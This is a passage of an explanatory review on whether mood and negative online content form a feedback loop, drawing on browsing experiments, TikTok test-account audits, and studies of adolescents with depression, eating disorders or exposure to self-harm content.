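| Extra negativity of text when mood beforehand is 1 SD lower | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Fall in mood afterwards when text is 1 SD more negative | 0.044 | 0.093 |

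The second row adjusts for how people felt before they started. All four figures point towards a loop, but all are small. The figures for mood and later choice only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048 and 0.049, where the usual cut-off is 0.05).

If people were repairing their moods, those who began a session unhappy should have read more positive text. Neither study found reliable evidence of this, and in study 2 the relationship was slightly in the opposite direction. People might still repair a bad mood with funny videos, but the method scored only text and could not detect this.

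Brimmel, Kurten and colleagues (2026), in *The Interrelationships Between Adolescents’ Online Affective Perceptions and Momentary Affect*, also looked at both directions. They prompted 116 adolescents to report their mood and their experience of social media during daily life. Good moods went with good experiences of chatting and viewing, and bad moods with bad ones, but the links from social media to mood were generally stronger than the reverse. Those links involved chatting for bad moods and viewing for good moods. The adolescents rated how the content felt to them, and a teenager in a bad mood may read a neutral message as unfriendly. That would link mood to experience even if mood did not affect what the teenager chose to look at.

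### The experiment with negative pages

To test for cause and effect, Kelly and Sharot had 102 participants read web pages in Study 3. Fifty-five read two pages picked at random from a set of six very negative ones, and 47 read two from a set of six neutral ones. Everyone rated their mood before and after reading, then browsed freely for ten minutes and submitted their history.

The people who had read negative pages felt worse afterwards than those who had read neutral ones. The partial eta-squared was 0.151, meaning that the type of page explained about 15% of the variation in later mood that earlier mood, age and gender did not explain. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 a large effect. The exact size is uncertain, however, because the paper contains errors. Its coefficient, standard error and t value are inconsistent, and its group averages contradict the text by showing the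 negative group in the better mood.

During the free browsing, the group that had read negative pages also chose pages with more strongly negative words, about 34 per thousand compared with 26 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.44 SD.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers advertised the two versions separately, with identical wording and within 35 minutes of each other, and relied on the people who signed up for each being alike, rather than actively assigning them to groups at random. They also left out 37 of the 139 people who finished, because their browsing histories contained too little text. If negative pages affected how much people went on to read, these exclusions could have made the remaining groups less comparable.

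The other weakness is that mood may not be the reason for the later choices. In study 2, a mood 1 SD lower went with text only 0.097 SD more negative. At that rate, mood would have to fall by about 4.5 SD to produce the 0.44 SD difference in what people read, but the partial eta-squared implies a fall of 0.8 SD at most. Chance could explain part of this gap, since with so few participants the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.83 SD. Curiosity could also explain it, since someone who has just read about a crime might look up the trial whatever their mood. To separate the effects of mood and curiosity, an experiment could lower people's mood with something unrelated to the web, such as sad music, and then record what they browse.

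Kelly and Sharot studied self-guided browsing, in which people chose which pages to visit. They did not change or measure a recommender, whereas Facebook's well-known emotion experiment altered real news feeds. They speculate that algorithms trained on past behaviour might strengthen the loop by promoting more negative content to people who already read it. They also speculate that algorithms might hide the loop by drawing people away from what they would have looked for.

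### Labels that predict how a page will feel

Study 4 tested whether people would choose differently if they knew how a page was likely to make them feel. Kelly and Sharot showed 109 people three pages of Google results, each with one positive, one neutral and one negative link on the same topic. Participants picked a link and spent 90 seconds on the linked page. About half of them also saw a small scale beside each link, running from "feel better" to "feel worse", with an arrow showing where that page fell.

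People who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages. The effect was modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and the increase in positive choices fell just short of significance. As in study 3, the researchers did not actively randomise the groups.

In a follow-up, 200 new participants saw the labels and made six choices each. They chose positive pages 48% of the time, neutral pages 28% and negative pages 24%. Their mood was better after pages with better labels. But there was no group without labels, so the follow-up can't show that labels raise mood overall. A "feel worse" label might also lower someone's mood by leading them to expect a bad experience.

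The labels are still informative about the second link. The "feel worse" label put some people off, but it would have drawn people in if most of them actively wanted negative material. This suggests that part of the negative reading in the first two studies happened because people didn't foresee how a page would make them feel. A recommender that learns from clicks would treat these readers the same as those who wanted negative material.

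Kelly and Sharot don't recommend labelling pages by emotion alone, because unpleasant information can be worth having, for example when someone looks up whether smoking causes cancer. They have built a browser plug-in that also scores search results on how much they help a person act and how much they add to the person's knowledge.

### How strong would the loop be?

A simple model can combine the two links from study 2 into a loop between mood and content. The model is only an illustration, and Kelly and Sharot did not propose it.

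Let mₜ be how far a person's mood is from its usual level at session t, measured in SDs, so that a dip is a negative number. The lower the mood, the more negative the content:

extra negative content = −k × 0.097 × mₜ

Here k is how far an algorithm amplifies the person's own choice. At k = 1, the person gets as much extra negative content as people in study 2 chose for themselves. At k = 5, the same dip brings five times as much. The content then changes mood:

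change in mood = −0.093 × extra negative content = k × 0.009 × mₜ

The figure 0.009 is the product of the two links, 0.097 × 0.093. If a share p of any dip would last until the next session anyway, then:

mₜ₊₁ = (p + k × 0.009) × mₜ

A dip fades if the number in brackets is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With p at 0.9, so that a tenth of any dip would disappear between sessions without the loop, the results are:

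| Amplification (k) | Share of a dip left after one session | Sessions until the dip halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 0.900 | 6.6 |
| 1 (own choices only) | 0.909 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.945 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 69 |
| 12 | 1.008 | never; it doubles in about 87 |

On these figures, people's own choices delay recovery from a bad mood by less than one session. An algorithm that amplified those choices fivefold would make a bad mood last much longer, but the mood would still pass. It would keep getting worse only if k were above about 11. At that point, a mood 1 SD lower would bring content more than 1 SD more negative, so the feed would have to follow the user's mood very closely.

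The result depends most on p. In general, a dip grows if

k > (1 − p) ÷ 0.009

If half of a bad mood disappears between sessions, k has to exceed 56, but if only 2% disappears, 2.3 is enough. Frequent use also lowers the threshold, because it leaves less time for recovery. If 90% of a dip lasts from one day to the next and the person opens the app five times a day, about 98% lasts from one session to the next, and the threshold is again about 2.3. This assumes that every short session does as much as study 2's half-hour and that its effect lasts as long as any other bad mood. The researchers asked about mood straight after browsing, so the effect could have worn off within the hour.

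The strength of the links is also uncertain. Study 1's figures give a product of 0.0036 instead of 0.009, which raises the threshold from 11 to about 28. By contrast, if a 0.8 SD fall in mood had caused the whole 0.44 SD difference in later browsing in the experiment, the link from mood to choice would be more than five times as strong as in study 2, and the threshold would drop to about 2. Results from the same paper are therefore compatible with a loop that almost never runs away and with one that needs only modest amplification to do so.

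These numbers may also not apply to a single person, because Study 2 compared different people on one day. Those who felt worse may have been generally unhappy people who usually read grim news, which would produce the same figures even if nobody's reading changed with their mood.

The model also assumes that the links stay the same however long the loop runs, though boredom with sad videos would weaken them. If people choose videos that repair their moods, the 0.009 becomes negative and the loop speeds up recovery. Neither p nor k has a measured value, so the numbers in the table only illustrate how the parts interact.

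### Whether people with depression respond more strongly

Averages across a general sample may hide a stronger loop in some people. *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, a diary study, followed 479 adolescents, about 17% of whom had clinical depression, for 100 days. Those with depression spent no more time scrolling than the others and posted no more often. But they reported feeling twice as insecure after scrolling and nearly twice as rejected when talking to friends online, and they were more preoccupied with feedback.

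A study of screen time alone would have found no difference between these groups. Their diaries don't show whether the depressed adolescents saw worse content or reacted more strongly to the same content. In the model, the first would be a stronger link from mood to content, and the second a stronger link from content to mood.

Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, looked at reactions to feedback in actual behaviour. They analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users, and asked whether people who got more likes per post on one day posted more on the next. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes people more likely to repeat what earned it. The team then compared people with more and less depression in three datasets:

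- 1,045 users who had tweeted that they had a depression diagnosis, and 5,001 users picked at random;
- 601 users who answered an advertisement and rated how often they had felt depressed in the past four weeks;
- 1,089 users from a recruitment website who completed a standard depression questionnaire.

In all three datasets, likes had a more positive effect on the next day's posting among people with more depression. The differences were tiny, at 0.013, 0.026 and 0.008 in standardised units. The team had registered its plan for the third dataset in advance, so that result is less likely to have come from trying many analyses and reporting the best one.

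The datasets agree less than they appear to. In the third dataset, more likes led on average to slightly less posting, and depression only weakened that tendency. People in that dataset who said a doctor had diagnosed them with depression did not differ significantly from the rest. The second dataset gave a clear result when the team split people into high and low depression, but not when it used the full five-point scale. The team also found no consistent effect for retweets, though one might expect them to be rewarding too.

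The direction of the result is still surprising, because laboratory studies usually find that people with depression respond less to rewards. Mirea and colleagues suggest that the small sums of money in those experiments may not motivate people as much as approval from others. Someone who gets little approval offline may value it more on social media. Being strongly affected by likes may also make people depressed, since getting few likes would then hurt more. The team measured depression only once per person, so it can't tell which came first.

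This loop differs from the one between sad moods and sad content because the reward comes from other users, although a recommender influences how many of them see a post and therefore how many likes it can get. Even someone who never watches sad videos could be caught in this kind of loop if they post more after a good day and withdraw after a bad one.

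## What test accounts show about short-video feeds

In a test-account audit, researchers give each account a fixed rule about what to watch. If two groups of accounts differ only in their rule, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from the rule.

A difference between test accounts' feeds has to be consistent because feeds also vary by chance. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran TikTok accounts side by side with the same behaviour. The hashtag overlap between a video from one feed and a video from the other averaged only 10%, compared with about 20% for two videos from the same feed. An audit that uses only one account for each set of behaviour rules is therefore weak evidence.

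### Why watch time matters

In most audits of TikTok, test accounts signal an interest by watching some videos for longer than others. Users "like" few of the videos they see, but every video they see produces a watch time. In tests in January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time influenced recommendations more than likes or follows did. Playing videos on a chosen topic twice had only slightly more effect than playing them once, but playing them four times clearly increased the number of recommended videos on that topic. A user can therefore fill a feed with sad videos without liking any of them or following anyone.

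### Early investigations

The Wall Street Journal made this method famous in 2021. According to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, the newspaper created over 100 automated accounts with assigned interests, expressed only by pausing on or rewatching certain videos. The best-known account, kentucky_96, lingered on sad videos. 9to5Mac reports that after 224 videos, or about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it from then on were about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that the bots did not behave like real users.

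The 93% comes from one account out of more than 100. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) reports a larger test with comparison groups. Amnesty and its technical partners set up 40 automated accounts in the United States and Kenya, all with a stated age of 13. Each scrolled for just under an hour a day for ten days and rewatched a video only if its description contained a term from the account's list. There were four kinds of account:

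- one used 150 terms related to mental health;
- one started with the same 150 terms and switched halfway to 64 terms more closely tied to depression and self-harm;
- one combined the 150 terms with 480 general ones, on subjects such as animals, travel and comedy;
- one used only the general terms.

TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts, which left 31 for the analysis. Among US accounts focused only on mental health, videos with mental health terms peaked at 40% to 55% of the feed between the fifth and eighth days. They stayed under 10% for accounts with a wider focus. In a sample of 540 videos from the accounts focused on mental health, reviewers judged 17% of those from the first day and 44% of those from the tenth potentially harmful.

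The label "potentially harmful" was broad. Of the 147 videos in the sample with this label, 68 showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. About 4% of all the videos in the sample made light of these problems, glamorised them or encouraged people to hurt themselves. Amnesty argues that even the milder posts can do harm when they fill a feed, which an audit can't test.

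The feeds of accounts that mixed mental health with general interests did not narrow. Mental health terms appeared in less than 1.5% of their videos. Amnesty suggests that the general interests outweighed the mental health ones, since those accounts had three times as many general terms and TikTok has far more videos to match them. A teenager who watches sad videos but also plenty about dogs and football may therefore get a much milder feed than the accounts behind the headline figures.

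Accounts that followed the same rule also differed, with some reaching their first peak after 500 to 600 videos and others only after 1,500 to 2,000. Amnesty acknowledged that its sample was too small for statistical tests.

### How far a feed narrows

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues followed the process more closely, using 42 automated accounts and about 128,000 videos in the summer of 2024. Each account was set up to favor gaming, food or both. A language model checked whether each video's description and hashtags matched the account's assigned topics. If they did, the account liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. It left other videos after 5% to 10% of their length.

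The team used a statistical method for detecting sudden changes to find when the feed began to favour the account's interest. This happened after an average of 66 videos for gaming accounts, 140 for food accounts and 93 for accounts with both interests. Most accounts reached this point within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole run, which usually lasted about a week, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming, 52% for food and 67% for both.

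The feeds did not keep narrowing until nothing else was left. For gaming accounts, the chance that the next video would be about gaming was 68.4% after a gaming video and 67% after any other. If those chances stay fixed, the long-run share of gaming is

share = 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.316) = 68%

where 0.316 is the chance that something else follows a gaming video. The two chances are nearly equal, so the latest video made almost no difference to the next one. TikTok seems to have settled on giving the topic about two thirds of the feed. This looks less like the runaway version of the two-topic loop, in which one topic reached 97%, than like the version with random slots, which levelled off at 77%.

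Few people like, rewatch and follow every gaming video they come across, so these accounts sent an unusually strong signal. Baumann and colleagues had no accounts without interests to compare them with, because TikTok removed the ones they tried to run. The amount of narrowing also depends on the topic. It differed between gaming and food, perhaps because gaming videos are easier for the system to recognise or more plentiful, so we can't predict from either figure what would happen with sadness.

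### Searching for help

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) examines whether TikTok responds differently to a user who expresses distress and one who looks for help. From 1 to 7 January 2026, the team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran 30 new accounts, which received 8,727 videos.

On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched seven results per search, for 10 to 15 seconds each. It then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day and never searched again.

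A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged from a screenshot whether each video was about mental health. This took several seconds, so even a skipped video got about seven seconds of watch time. After that, the accounts followed one of three rules, with five accounts for each combination of search and rule:

- engaged accounts watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest;
- avoidant accounts skipped mental health videos and watched the rest for another 25 seconds;
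- passive accounts watched everything for 6 to 8 seconds.

None of them liked a video or followed anyone. The table shows the average share of each day's videos, including the search results from the first day.

| Viewing | Search | Mental health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
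| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The accounts' viewing affected their feeds much more than their earlier searches did. All six groups had similar feeds on the first day. On the second day, mental health content fell sharply for the passive and avoidant accounts, but for the engaged accounts it kept rising for several days before levelling off.

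Engaged accounts saw as much mental health content after a help search as after a distress search, but a smaller share of it was potentially harmful. The share was 39% after a help search and about 60% after a distress search (27.2 ÷ 45.3). In a typical day's 42 videos, that works out to seven or eight potentially harmful ones after a help search and about 11 after a distress search.

Jamie and colleagues suggest that the system treats both searches as signs of the same broad interest in mental health. A simpler explanation is that, after the first day, the audit's engaged accounts gave the same extra 25 seconds to every mental health video, whether it offered sound advice or made light of suffering. TikTok could infer from their watch time that they wanted a lot of mental health content, but not which kind. A real person looking for help might watch the advice and skip the rest, which could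 improve the mix further, but none of the accounts did this.

"Potentially harmful" again covers a wide range. The most common types were videos that brushed off distress with relentless positivity and videos that encouraged people to diagnose themselves. Videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common, but they appeared in every group of test accounts, including accounts used to ask for help.

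The labels are also rough. The team checked them against one person's judgement of 100 videos, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged videos that belong to the category, and recall is the share of videos in the category that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For mental health videos, recall was 100% but precision was 63%, which gives an F1 of 77%. The F1 was about 65% for potentially harmful videos and 64% for supportive ones.

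A precision of 63% means more than a third of the flagged videos were not about mental health. If the error rate was the same in every group, the true figure would be about 28% instead of 45% for engaged accounts, and about 7% to 13% instead of 11% to 20% for the others. The large gap between engaged and avoidant accounts would remain. But the same model also controlled the accounts' behavior, so the engaged ones also lingered on videos it had wrongly flagged, and TikTok may have responded by showing them more videos like those.

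Some of the paper's numbers can't be right. An appendix puts the potentially harmful share of recommended videos at about 42% for engaged accounts. Recommended videos made up about 95% of everything those accounts watched, so the overall share would have to be around 40%, but the same appendix gives 27% and 18%.

Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect, because mental health content never disappeared from the avoidant accounts' feeds. That may be true, but every account in the audit made a search, so there is no comparison group to show how much of this content new users see without searching. Some of the remaining videos may also have been wrongly classified as mental health content.

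### Accounts registered to minors

Platforms say they protect younger users, and several audits have compared accounts with different stated ages. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) compared accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and labelled 3,000 videos by hand. On TikTok, 7.8% of the videos in the younger account's feed were harmful, compared with 5.7% for the older one. On YouTube, the figures were 15% for the younger account and 8.2% for the older one.

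These percentages come from one account per age scrolling through 300 videos, so the difference on TikTok amounts to six or seven videos and could easily be chance. The gap on YouTube is less likely to be chance. Most of the harmful videos were low-severity, a category that included satire and stand-up comedy on sensitive subjects. Harmful videos about mental health or risky behaviour made up less than 2% of the younger account's TikTok feed.

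Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found almost no difference in harmful content between younger and older accounts. They ran ten accounts with a stated age of 13 and ten with a stated age just over 18 in Italy for four days, and collected over 7,000 videos. GPT-4o, reading only the videos' descriptions, classed fewer than 10% as harmful in each age group. Searching for sensitive terms raised the share to about 28% in both groups. Two of the younger accounts had much worse feeds than the rest, with 14% and 25% of videos classed as harmful. However, when people checked a sample of 100 videos, they agreed with only 59% of GPT-4o's harmful labels.

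Neither audit found that stating a lower age led to a safer feed. But the scrolling accounts had no particular interests, so the results show what a new user sees before a feedback loop has had much chance to form.

Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a test of what happens when a young user shows an interest. In July and August 2025, a researcher manually operated three accounts in France with a stated age of 13, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost everything in all three feeds was about mental health, and up to half of it was sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did so within three hours.

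The team then measured how strongly the feed responded. They cut off the viewing history of one of these accounts at five different points and had two new automated accounts replay each version with the same watch times. After a 30-minute pause, they collected at least 201 recommendations per account without sending any further signals. Two more accounts watched only harmless videos, for a total of 12.

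When rewatched sad or depressive videos made up 4.9% of a TikTok test account's viewing history, such videos made up almost 13% of its recommendations. When they made up 7.6% of the history, their share of recommendations was 16%. Amnesty concludes that TikTok multiplies a young user's interest in such content.

The size of that multiplication is uncertain. The researcher had also rewatched mental health videos that were not sad, so 4.9% probably understates the interest shown in the replayed history. New accounts also get some sad videos regardless of what they watch, and all three manual accounts got them in their first five minutes, so the increase caused by watching is smaller than the full 13%.

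TikTok did not comment before publication. Afterwards, according to Particle News, it said that the method predetermined the outcome and that TikTok provides experiences suited to users' ages. The criticism of the method is reasonable for the manual accounts, because a personalised feed is bound to get sadder if someone rewatches every sad video and skips nearly everything else.

TikTok has told EU regulators that it takes steps to prevent concentrated content on sadness, loneliness and similar topics, and nothing in the test method stopped those safeguards from working. In its 2024 risk assessment, which Amnesty International quotes, TikTok acknowledges that some concentrated content may cause harm even if it breaks no rules.

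### How long the findings last

Audits of TikTok can go out of date quickly because its system and what its users post keep changing. Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat two earlier audits, one by Boeker and Urman and the other by Vombatkere and colleagues. The attempt took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code was broken. The papers also left out details such as how long an account should watch each video.

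Most importantly, watch time had become the strongest influence on the feed by early 2025. In 2022, Boeker and Urman had reported that following a creator had the strongest influence and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. Videos on an account's chosen topics made up about 36% of its feed, roughly consistent with the 30% to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had found.

TikTok may not be the only reason for the change. In some of the earlier tests, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to favour for less time than other videos. Mosnar and colleagues also asked TikTok for its records of their accounts under EU privacy law. The viewing histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website, so the recommender may never have received the likes and follows.

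This could affect other audits, such as Baumann's, whose accounts also ran in a web browser. If TikTok ignored their likes and follows, rewatching alone may have caused most of the narrowing.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. When Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries, the feeds were about a tenth as similar as those of accounts in the same country, using a strict measure of shared hashtags. Using a looser measure that counted any match, similarity was about 65% across countries and 80% to 90% within one.

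TikTok banned five of the team's accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards. If it treated suspected bots differently before banning them, their feeds may not match what a person would have seen.

When the team repeated some tests within a short time, the conclusions stayed the same. An audit can therefore be reliable for the period it covers but a poor guide to the platform a few years later. The UCLA percentages describe the platform in January 2026. The basic pattern, that lingering on a topic brings more of it, is better supported because separate teams have found it in audits since 2021, using different topics and measures.

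### From accounts to people

The effect on the public depends on how many people behave like each kind of test account. Suppose that, after a distressed or help-seeking search, 5% of people watch as the engaged UCLA accounts did and the rest watch like the passive ones. Mental health content would then fill about 20% of these people's feeds on average. If half of them watched like the engaged accounts, it would fill about 32%. The audit does not show which split is closer to the truth.

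Most people also behave less consistently than a program, because they get bored, fall asleep or pass the phone to a friend. In the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, extreme content stopped spreading through the feed once users chose according to their own tastes. The results from Amnesty's accounts with mixed interests are consistent with this.

Automated accounts can also understate the problem. Those in Amnesty's 2023 audit relied on words in the video descriptions, so they missed videos that were sad only in their music or on-screen captions. A person drawn to sad videos recognises these at least as well as the researchers who operated other accounts by hand. On those manual accounts, mental health content dominated the feed in under 21 minutes, compared with four to five hours on the automated ones.

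Real viewing histories offer some support for the audits. A Washington Post analysis of nearly 900 US users, summarised by FlowingData, found that compared with many other topics, watching a mental health video more easily led to more of the same, and the content was harder to get rid of.

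## What people with symptoms are shown

The Washington Post used real viewing histories to compare mental health videos with videos on other topics. To find out whether people with poorer mental health receive a different feed, researchers also need a symptom score for each user, and few studies have both viewing histories and symptom scores.

### Depressive symptoms and personal feeds

In June 2026, Carole Leung of the University of Texas at Dallas and her colleagues published a pilot study of 60 young adults, mostly women, with an average age of 20. According to epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), each participant watched two sets of short videos, one from their own TikTok or Instagram account and the other from new accounts with no viewing history. The team sorted the recommended videos by topic. The most common topic was friendships and romantic relationships,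 at about 20% of recommendations, and the team rated these videos as positive, neutral or negative.

Participants with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive relationship videos in their feeds, and more negative and neutral ones. This remained true after the researchers accounted for sex and total screen time.

While participants watched, the team recorded electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and compared the left and right sides of the front of the brain. Researchers interpret relatively more activity on the right as a sign of more negative emotional processing. Participants with more symptoms showed this pattern while watching their own recommendations but not while watching videos from new accounts. The pattern was also stronger in participants whose feeds contained fewer positive relationship videos.

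On average, participants' brain activity was the same for both sets of videos, and they said they liked their own recommendations more. If personalisation does harm, it may harm some users while most enjoy their recommendations.

A study of 60 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.35 or stronger. Kelly and Sharot's correlations between symptoms and negative reading were less than half that strong, and reliably detecting one of that size would take over 400 people. Small studies that do find a link therefore tend to overestimate its strength. The contrast between the two sets of videos is also uncertain. In a sample of 60, a correlation of 0.30 is statistically significant and one of 0.15 is not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

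Events in the participants' lives may also explain part of the result. Someone who has just been through a break-up will probably linger on videos about break-ups and report more depressive symptoms, whatever the algorithm does. Leung's team is now collecting data on 13- to 16-year-olds for a possible long-term study of feeds and mood.

### Eating disorders and recovery videos

Researchers have studied feeds in more detail among people with eating disorders. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used a month of TikTok data from 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. The data covered 1.03 million videos, or about 11,000 per person and more than 350 a day. The team looked for four kinds of video: appearance-focused, dieting, exercise, and "toxic" videos that encourage eating disorders. They then modelled how likely each group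 was to receive these videos and to "like" them.

Psychology Perspective's *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* describes the finding as algorithms specifically targeting vulnerable young women. A comparison of feeds can't establish targeting, because a system that follows watch time would send more dieting videos to people with eating disorders if they spent longer watching them, even without any information about their health.

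If one group receives far more dieting videos but likes them only slightly more often, the system may be exaggerating a small difference in interest. But likes are a poor measure of interest on TikTok, because someone with anorexia might watch a dieting video twice and never like it.

People trying to recover face a related problem, because videos that support recovery cover much the same subjects as videos that undermine it. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds in a month of TikTok records from 42 people with eating disorders. This may be the same group as in the earlier study, which also had 42 people with eating disorders, about 76% of them with anorexia in both papers.

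| Per person, over one month | Recovery videos | Videos promoting eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 139 | 39 |
| Median number | 67 | 13.5 |
| Highest number | 750 | 157 |
| Average share of feed | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest share of feed | 15.8% | 20.2% |

The typical participant saw only about one harmful video every two days. A few saw many more, and harmful videos made up a fifth of one person's feed.

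People who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more harmful ones. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.91, where 1 would mean the participants ranked in exactly the same order on both. It was still 0.81 after the team controlled for the total number of videos each person received, so heavy TikTok use doesn't explain the link.

The label "recovery" is also unreliable. The team examined 250 public posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as romanticised illness or body comparisons. About 58% contained material that clearly supported recovery, and some contained both.

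The counts rely on hashtags, which many creators leave out or disguise, so they probably miss some videos of both kinds. The team left videos with both kinds of hashtag out of its main analysis, but including them did not change the pattern.

It is less clear that watching recovery videos causes people to be shown the harmful ones. The correlation is across people, and someone preoccupied with food may linger on both kinds. Griffiths and colleagues did not check which came first in each feed, though a University of Melbourne project, *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders*, will examine timing. Some evidence comes from research by Golbeck, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, which found that Pinterest recommended material that reinforces eating disorders after users viewed recovery posts. In the UCLA audit, TikTok accounts that had searched for help with depression also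 received potentially harmful videos.

Participants whose feeds had more of either kind of video did not have more severe symptoms, and the correlations with severity were all between −0.08 and 0.08. But the study had only a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and a 9% chance of detecting one of 0.1. Everyone in the analysis also had an eating disorder, so it can't show whether their feeds differ from those of healthy people. Previous research, including the 2024 study, had linked content that promotes eating disorders to more severe symptoms.

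### Self-harm content that users did not search for

A much larger study, *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* by Bear, Soneson and colleagues, asked teenagers what they had seen instead of examining their feeds. It used a 2025 survey of 32,102 students aged 11 to 18 in England. Of those who answered the question, 34.5% had seen self-harm content online in the past month. The figure was 42% among girls and 24% among boys. More than half of those who had seen such content had seen it only once or twice, but 6% of all who answered had seen it "several times".

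Two thirds of the students who had seen self-harm content said it had appeared among suggestions in their feeds, and only 8% had searched for it, according to the University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026).

The team also compared routes of exposure with depression scores. The table gives the odds ratio for a 1 SD higher depression score, with anxiety, loneliness, bullying and other factors held constant. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

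| How students came across self-harm content | Share of exposed students | Odds ratio per SD of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Only without seeking it | 72.9% | 1.53 |
| Only by searching | 2.7% | 2.30 |
| Only because someone sent it to them | 3.0% | 1.28 |
| A mixture of these routes | 12.1% | 1.84 |

The remaining students reported seeing self-harm content only in other ways. All the odds ratios compare students with those who saw no such content. If about 27% of otherwise similar students with average depression scores saw it only when they weren't looking for it, an odds ratio of 1.53 would raise that share to about 37% among students whose scores were 1 SD higher. The same difference in scores would raise the share who searched for it from 1.4% to 3.1%. Depression was therefore more strongly associated with searching, but far more students with depressive symptoms came across the content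 without looking for it.

Students can influence their feeds without searching, so the survey does not establish that the algorithm, rather than their own behaviour, was responsible for most of this exposure. Someone who pauses on a sad video may later be shown one about self-harm and correctly say they never looked for it. Students with depression may also be more likely to notice and remember such videos, and the survey relies on memory throughout. It took place mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. "Self-harm content" ranges from recovery stories to graphic images, so the one in three did not all see something dangerous.

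A survey for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that campaigns against harmful online content, found a similar difference between teenagers. Revealing Reality (2025) surveyed 1,897 people aged 13 to 17 in 20 UK schools, and 37% had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week. Among those with low wellbeing, the figure was 68%, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Half of girls saw high-risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content*. The charity argued that algorithms were targeting the teenagers at greatest risk. TikTok replied that the study "generalises health and wellness content as inherently risky", according to The Independent. The survey also could not separate the platform's contribution from that of the teenagers' own viewing.

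There is good evidence that people's own choices contribute to what they see. In the Australian survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, young people with personal experience of self-harm or suicide had 2.65 times the odds of having seen such content, and about seven times the odds of having searched for it, compared with other young people. But among people of all ages who had seen this content, only about a fifth had searched for it.

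People who look for self-harm content can also be shown more of it than they wanted. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* surveyed about 5,280 people, most of whom had harmed themselves at some point, and 83% had seen such content without searching for it. About 35% said seeing or sharing it worsened their mood, and 1.5% said it improved their mood. Just over half said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. An average effect could therefore hide large differences in how the same person responds at different times.

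### How users describe their feeds

Interviews can reveal behaviour that surveys and viewing records miss, though they can't measure how common an experience is. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026), 27 young people in the UK, aged 14 to 19, shared screenshots of their TikTok or Instagram recommendations and discussed them for about an hour.

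Several people described the feedback loop in their own lives. A 19-year-old woman said that when she felt low she would open Instagram for a break, pause on a few videos that reflected her mood, and then "it just spirals". Others had influenced their feeds by accident. An 18-year-old man left critical comments on homophobic videos and received more of them. "TikTok doesn't know that I'm commenting because I dislike it," he said.

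The team's companion paper on the same interviews, *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (2026), gives examples of mood-congruent choice and mood repair. One 17-year-old thought that people in a bad state of mind engage more with videos about self-harm or eating disorders because they find them relatable, and scroll past the same videos when they are happier. A 19-year-old went on TikTok when she wasn't feeling okay, hoping to see something cute. A 17-year-old used social media to distract himself after a bereavement.

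Many participants valued videos about mental health. An 18-year-old said that someone struggling alone in their room could at least see that other people had the same problems. But one participant who had found self-harm content validating at 13 later came to see it as harmful, and was upset when it still appeared years afterwards. A recommender that learns from old behaviour may keep recommending content about a problem the user no longer has.

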